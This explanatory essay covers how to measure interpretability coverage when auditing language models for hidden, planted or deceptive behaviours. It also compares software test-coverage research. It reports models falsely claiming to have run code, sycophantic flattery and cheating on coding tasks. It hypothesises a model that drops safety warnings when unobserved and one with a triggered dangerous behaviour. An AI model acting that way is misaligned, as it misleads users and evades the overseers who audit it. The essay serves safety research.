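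The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The experiment is narrower than an audit because it gives the agent both the behaviour and a possible cause. It also excludes tools that intervene on the network, since they could test the possible cause directly instead of predicting its effect.

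Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have a method that works on some natural behaviours. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up from this limited training, and other models should need more. The score is

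$$R = \frac{\text{rating of the behaviour after limited training}}{\text{rating after training all the parameters}}$$

The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search by other researchers had failed to bring out. The method also distinguished five planted models from matched controls, which ten kinds of prompting had failed to do, and seven AuditBench models from the original model.

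The method only detects behaviours. A high score doesn't show where the behaviour is or how it works, and someone has to think of the behaviour before they can write the examples. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### How well planted behaviours stand in for real ones

When researchers plant behaviours in a model, they know what there is to find, so they can measure recall, the share of existing problems that an audit finds. On an ordinary model they can usually measure only precision, the share of reported problems that are real.

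But planting a behaviour may make it too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural behaviour may be more spread out. Tests on planted behaviours may also overstate how well questioning the model works. One commenter under Neel Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) noted that developers put far more work into making a commercial assistant's answers sound friendly than researchers put into a test model's. In a real product, the internals might therefore be a more reliable guide than the answers, which would favour internal methods.

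Making planted behaviours more realistic creates another problem, discussed in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* A behaviour planted only by simple training may be much easier to interpret than real deception, but if researchers can use any method, they may produce a model that defeats tools that would have caught a real case.

Sam Marks suggests also testing on models that companies have released, using the problems users found as the answer key. These problems include the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on coding tasks. This would make the test more natural, though the key would still contain only problems that someone had noticed.

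A list can even distract an auditor from whatever isn't on it. Petri starts from a fixed set of instructions, mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from Petri. Karvonen and colleagues' search for unexpected responses can add entries that nobody had foreseen, but it too depends on the prompts.

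### Explaining only the components that matter for safety

One proposal in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was to explain more than 98% of what the safety-relevant components do and ignore the rest of the network. If only 1% of the components matter for deception, this would reduce the work to 1% of what explaining the whole network would take.

The objection was that it seems very hard to explain these components so well without understanding others. A component reads what earlier layers have written into the residual stream. Suppose one feature makes the model hide a failed test, and it activates when five earlier features have the right values. A researcher can describe its effect on the output, but to say when it will activate, they have to explain those five features, and then whatever activates them. Researchers also need a way to tell which components are relevant to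 safety before understanding them.

If most components remain unexplained, those behind a dangerous behaviour such as deception may be among them. The chance of missing the deception depends on how many components would reveal it. Suppose researchers understand a random share $c$ of the components. If understanding any one of $k$ components is enough to recognise the deception, they miss it with probability $(1-c)^k$. At $c = 90\%$, that is 10% for $k = 1$ and 0.1% for $k = 3$. If they have to understand all $k$, they miss it with probability $1 - c^k$, which is 65% for $k = 10$ at the same coverage. Real coverage isn't random, since researchers tend to explain the easiest parts first.

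Even a complete account might not be enough. One participant imagined the whole model rewritten as a huge program in which every variable made sense and every step was easy to follow. The steps could still combine into unforeseen deception. For instance, one part might detect that nobody will review an answer, another might shorten unreviewed answers, and a third might treat safety warnings as the first thing to cut. Each part seems harmless, but together they would remove warnings whenever nobody is checking. The 205 pieces that Goodfire's small model uses at a typical token already form about 1.4 million groups of three.

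The same participant therefore doubted that interpretability would ever shift the odds against deception by more than a factor of ten, even if the research went well. A very clean program might be an exception, but they thought such a program was unlikely.

A commenter under Nanda's post was more hopeful about a model that researchers understand to 99.9%, and suggested, like Kovarik, running the explanation in place of the model. Another commenter agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that captured more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda also worried that a superintelligent system could hide something harmful in the part people thought they understood.

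### Whether incomplete coverage is useful

Amodei hopes that looking inside models might let us systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. In his May 2025 post, he argued that neither interpretability nor questioning a model is likely to provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough.

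Nanda argues that current tools miss features and misdescribe others, and that researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. He adds that models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules. He guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part of the model, but isn't sure. Above all, he doesn't know how much of a model one would have to understand to show that it contains no deception, whether 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

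Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding, as one safeguard among several. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, takes very little compute to run and can trigger a check that takes more. Steering might make a model act as if it isn't being tested, so that its answers are more revealing. Researchers can also use internal tools to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then check them by other means.

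The benefit depends on whether the safeguards miss different things. Suppose questioning finds 58% of hidden behaviours and an internal method finds 30%. If their failures are independent, the two together find

$$1 - 0.42 \times 0.70 \approx 71\%$$

If the internal method finds only behaviours that questioning also finds, the total stays at 58%. A weak method can still be worth adding if it works differently enough from the others to find behaviours they miss, so its success rate alone isn't enough to judge it by.

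After interviewing Nanda for his podcast in July 2025, Wiblin summarised the conversation by saying that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. This hope is reasonable for a model whose bad intentions show up repeatedly in concepts the tools can read. It is weaker if the tools always miss the same 10% of concepts. In that case, the chance of missing a given concept on all five of five separate occasions is still about 10%, compared with about 0.02% if every concept were equally likely to be missed each time.

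The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue also saw a use for partial understanding, since showing that a model is deceptive could be much easier than showing that it isn't. A single feature might lead researchers to a prompt on which the model tries to seize power, and they could confirm the behaviour by running the model. But the sceptics wanted internal methods to compete with simpler ones. To find out whether a model is thinking about deception, one of them would start by training a probe rather than interpreting individual neurons.

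Nanda's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described how the team had stopped aiming for complete understanding and turned to tasks connected to specific safety goals, where researchers can test whether a method works on today's models. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

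## Choosing a unit, computing the figure and checking someone else's

Researchers who need a coverage figure should start from the decision that depends on it. Two teams studying the same network may need different figures if one is deciding whether to release the model and the other is deciding which of two autoencoders to keep.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the decision and the result that would change it. "We will hold back the release if any of these five behaviours is still unexplained" is specific enough. "We want to know how well we understand the model" isn't, because no result would change anything.
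2. Choose an evaluation distribution that matches the decision. For a coding agent, this means records of the agent at work, plus prompts written to trigger rare behaviours. Keep each kind of input in its own set.
3. Choose the unit and its weight. If the units are tasks or behaviours, write out the whole list.
4. Fix the baseline and the test of explanation, including the ablation method, the cut-offs and the treatment of scores below 0 or above 1.
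5. Compute the figure, then put a random explanation through the same calculation.
6. Change one choice at a time and compute the figure again.
7. Report the average together with the worst-covered group and the number of examples in that group.

Researchers should choose the unit, weight, baseline and test before they see any results. Five units, three baselines and two tests can give up to 30 figures for one explanation, and a researcher who computes them all correctly can still publish only the highest.

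Some settings are hard to choose without looking at data, but that data can be kept separate from the evaluation set. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 resolution settings for their neuron groups and looked for the six that together explained the most held-out prompts. This could have inflated their headline figure, so they repeated the search using only the prompts they had used to build the groups, and found the same six settings.

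The random explanation shows how much of the score comes for free, as the shuffled neuron groups did for Shilov and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues froze every direction in an autoencoder's dictionary at a random value and trained only the rest. The result still explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. With the random dictionary as the zero point, the trained autoencoder explains

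$$\frac{85 - 58}{100 - 58} \approx 64\%$$

### Matching the unit to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable unit | What to keep fixed or report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking research progress | Pretraining compute recovered, or KL divergence | The same model and text every time |
| Comparing methods | KL divergence or loss on the same predictions | The number of parts each method may use per prediction |
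| Editing a model | Components that affect the target behaviour | Damage to the model's other abilities |
| Supporting a safety claim | Listed behaviours, weighted by severity | The worst-covered behaviour, and how often the same search finds planted ones |

A measure of progress needs room to rise as explanations improve. Compute recovered has that room, but loss recovered is often above 95% already, so it usually has little left. Scores on a new model can't be compared directly with scores on the old one, so a lab that switches models should score its old method on the new model before reporting any improvement.

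Component counts don't work for comparing methods that divide the network differently. One method may explain 30% of its features and another 40% of its parameter subcomponents, but these are shares of different things. Researchers can instead score both methods on how well they reproduce the model's outputs. This comparison is fair only if both may use about the same number of parts, since a method with more parts will usually fit better.

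Someone who wants to edit a model can leave most of it unexplained. To remove its knowledge of a dangerous virus, they need to know which components hold that knowledge and what else those components do. Suppose ablating 40 components cuts accuracy on questions about the virus from 90% to 10%, but also cuts accuracy on ordinary biology from 80% to 50%. The components matter for the target behaviour, but removing them does too much damage.

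A small worked example shows how much the choice of unit matters for a safety claim.

### One invented model in five units

A hypothetical model makes 1,000,000 predictions on a test set. The predictions fall into four groups, and each component, task and behaviour belongs to only one group. "Nats saved" is how much lower the model's loss is than the baseline's.

| Group | Predictions | Nats saved per prediction | Components | Tasks | Safety-relevant behaviours |
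|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 700,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 250,000 | 8 | 5,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 49,990 | 10 | 3,950 | 21 | 4 |
| Dangerous triggered behaviour | 10 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose researchers have explained all the syntax, 60% of the recall and nothing else. Coverage by loss is

$$\frac{700{,}000 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 250{,}000 \times 8}{700{,}000 \times 6 + 250{,}000 \times 8 + 49{,}990 \times 10 + 10 \times 10} = \frac{5{,}400{,}000}{6{,}700{,}000} \approx 80.6\%$$

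The same method gives the figures for the other units. The last column shows what the figures would be if the researchers went on to explain everything except the triggered behaviour.

| Unit | Syntax and 60% of recall | Everything except the triggered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 85.0% | 99.999% |
| Loss | 80.6% | 99.9985% |
| Components | 40% | 99.5% |
| Tasks | 35% | 97.5% |
| Safety-relevant behaviours | 0% | 80% |

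If only syntax and some recall are explained, someone writing a press release could truthfully give any figure from 0% to 85%. If everything but the triggered behaviour is explained, even the lowest figure is a reassuring 80%, yet the mechanism an auditor most needs to understand is still unknown. Weighting behaviours by severity would correct this. If the triggered behaviour counts a hundred times as much as each of the other four, coverage of behaviours is 4/104, or about 4%.

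The example assumes that "60% of recall" means the same in every unit, which is unlikely in a real model. Researchers usually explain common facts first, and these might account for 60% of the recall predictions but only 10% of the recall components. Coverage by prediction would still be 85%, while coverage by component would fall from 40% to 15%.

### Changing the choices and finding the worst group

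The next table keeps the explanation of syntax and 60% of recall, and changes one choice at a time.

| What changes | Coverage by prediction | Coverage by loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 80.6% |
| A stronger baseline, over which the model saves 1, 5, 9 and 9 nats in the four groups | 85.0% | 60.4% |
| A stricter test, which half of the recall explanations fail | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Agent transcripts with 300,000 syntax, 200,000 recall, 499,000 reasoning and 1,000 triggered predictions | 42.0% | 32.9% |

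Changing the text affects the figure most here, because the agent does far more reasoning than the original test set contains. A report on this model should give the range and identify the choice responsible for most of it. It should also identify which text resembles the model's actual use, since a range of 33% to 85% isn't much help to someone making a decision.

The worst-covered group scores 0% in every row. It still scores 0% after the researchers have explained everything except the triggered behaviour, when the average is close to 100%. This makes its score the most informative number in the example, but the score depends on how the analyst forms the groups. If the analyst counts the ten triggered predictions as reasoning, that group's coverage becomes 49,990 out of 50,000, and the lowest score is 99.98%.

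The number of examples also matters. Suppose researchers later find a mechanism for the triggered behaviour, and their explanation passes on all ten predictions. If $n$ independent tests all succeed, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. For ten tests this is 74%, so the explanation could still fail on about a quarter of such cases. Raising the bound to 99% takes about 300 successes. The trigger occurs in only ten of every million ordinary predictions, so collecting 300 cases would take about 30 million of them. The researchers would have to write prompts that set off the trigger instead.

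### How software testers measure coverage

Software engineers also have to choose a unit for coverage. A test suite is a set of small tests, each of which runs a program on some input and compares the result with an expected answer. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured it in three ways:

- Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run.
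- Decision coverage, or branch coverage, is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions, such as the "yes" and "no" of an "if".
- Modified condition coverage looks at the conditions inside each decision. Full coverage takes $2^n$ tests for a decision with $n$ conditions, one for each combination.

If a program prints a warning only when the road is both dark and icy, one test with a dark, icy road runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But the test covers only one of the two outcomes (50%) and one of the four combinations of conditions (25%). In a real program, the chart-drawing library JFreeChart, the developers' own tests covered 54% of statements, 45% of decisions and 27% by modified condition coverage. The avionics standard DO-178B sets the unit by how critical the software is, and requires full coverage by a criterion close to modified condition coverage for the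 most critical aircraft software.

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether coverage predicts how many faults a test suite finds. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the tests of five large Java programs, planted thousands of small faults in the programs, such as a reversed condition, and counted how many each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was usually low to moderate, and for one program it dropped from at least 0.8 to almost zero. They concluded that low coverage helps developers find under-tested code, but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

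Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, which Holmes co-wrote, object to comparing test suites of equal size. Size and coverage rise together, so holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and faults found. Developers also don't set out to write a fixed number of tests. Chen and colleagues instead took 231 real faults and built suites by adding a test only if it raised coverage. On average, these suites found the fault more often than random suites of the same size. So coverage is a good guide to which test to add next, but this doesn't mean that a suite with 90% coverage will find 90% of the faults.

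Later work with language models shows how much the correlation between coverage and bugs caught depends on the weighting and on which version of the code the models see. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, the models whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more bugs. The correlation was 0.86 when every method counted equally, but 0.54 when methods with more branches counted for more. The correlation was weak when the models saw the buggy code. A model may take the bug for the intended behaviour and write a test that requires it.

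A test can make a fault produce a wrong output and still not detect it. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied faults in code written by language models, keeping only those that most tests would miss. Test suites with the highest achievable branch coverage made 38.9% of these faults produce a wrong output. But the tests' expected answers were often wrong too, and the suites detected only about 1–2% of the faults.

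*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses the written request for a program as its unit, instead of the program's code. It reports that tests guided by this unit found 31 faults on one benchmark and 28 on another that tests guided by code coverage missed. Tests guided by code coverage found only 4 and 5 faults that the other tests missed.

These results suggest that a coverage figure for a neural network will be more useful for finding unexamined parts than for showing that the work is finished. Seeing the output change after ablating a component doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise a problem, just as running a faulty line of code doesn't. Software testers also face the problem of equal weights. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) mentions a measure called Productive Coverage, whose designers wanted to avoid treating all test goals alike. The comparison with software is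 limited, though, because a program's statements and branches can be counted from the code, whereas the number of features in a network depends on the dictionary. Deciding whether someone has explained a component is also partly a judgement, while a tool can record whether a test ran a line. Testers can check their metrics against hundreds of real bugs that developers have fixed, but interpretability researchers mostly have behaviours they planted themselves. The choice of unit may also matter more for networks. In Inozemtseva and Holmes's data, all three units ranked test suites almost identically. In the invented model, explaining only the reasoning group would cover 5% of predictions and four of the five behaviours, while explaining syntax and 60% of recall would cover 85% of predictions and none of the behaviours.

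### Signs of a misleading figure

Suppose a company announces that its researchers understand 99.5% of a model. A reader should look for five warning signs:

- The company names no baseline. If the figure is a share of loss, the reader should ask for the losses of the baseline, the explanation and the full model.
- There is no random control. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.
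- The researchers drew up the list of units after they had the result. In the invented model, a team that decides late that the triggered behaviour is "out of scope" moves from four out of five behaviours to four out of four. A list with a date from before the work began rules this out.
- The average comes without its worst group. The reader should ask for the coverage and number of examples in each group, and who chose the groups.
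- The company presents a share of components as a share of behaviour. In the invented model, 99.5% is the share of components explained when only the triggered behaviour is left. "We have explained 99.5% of the components" can easily turn into "we can explain 99.5% of what the model does" in a summary. The second statement isn't even a safe approximation, because syntax uses 10% of the components for 70% of the predictions.

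When the company gives only an average, a reader who knows roughly how large a group is can still work out the lowest coverage it could have. If the average is $C$, the group has a share $s$ of the total weight, and no unit scores above 1, the group's coverage is at least

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1 - C}{s}\right)$$

With 85% of predictions explained, at least 79% of syntax predictions must be explained, because syntax makes up 70% of the total. For recall, the minimum is 40%. Reasoning is about 5% of predictions, so possibly none of it is explained. The triggered behaviour is 0.001% of predictions, so only an average above 99.999% guarantees that researchers have explained any of it.
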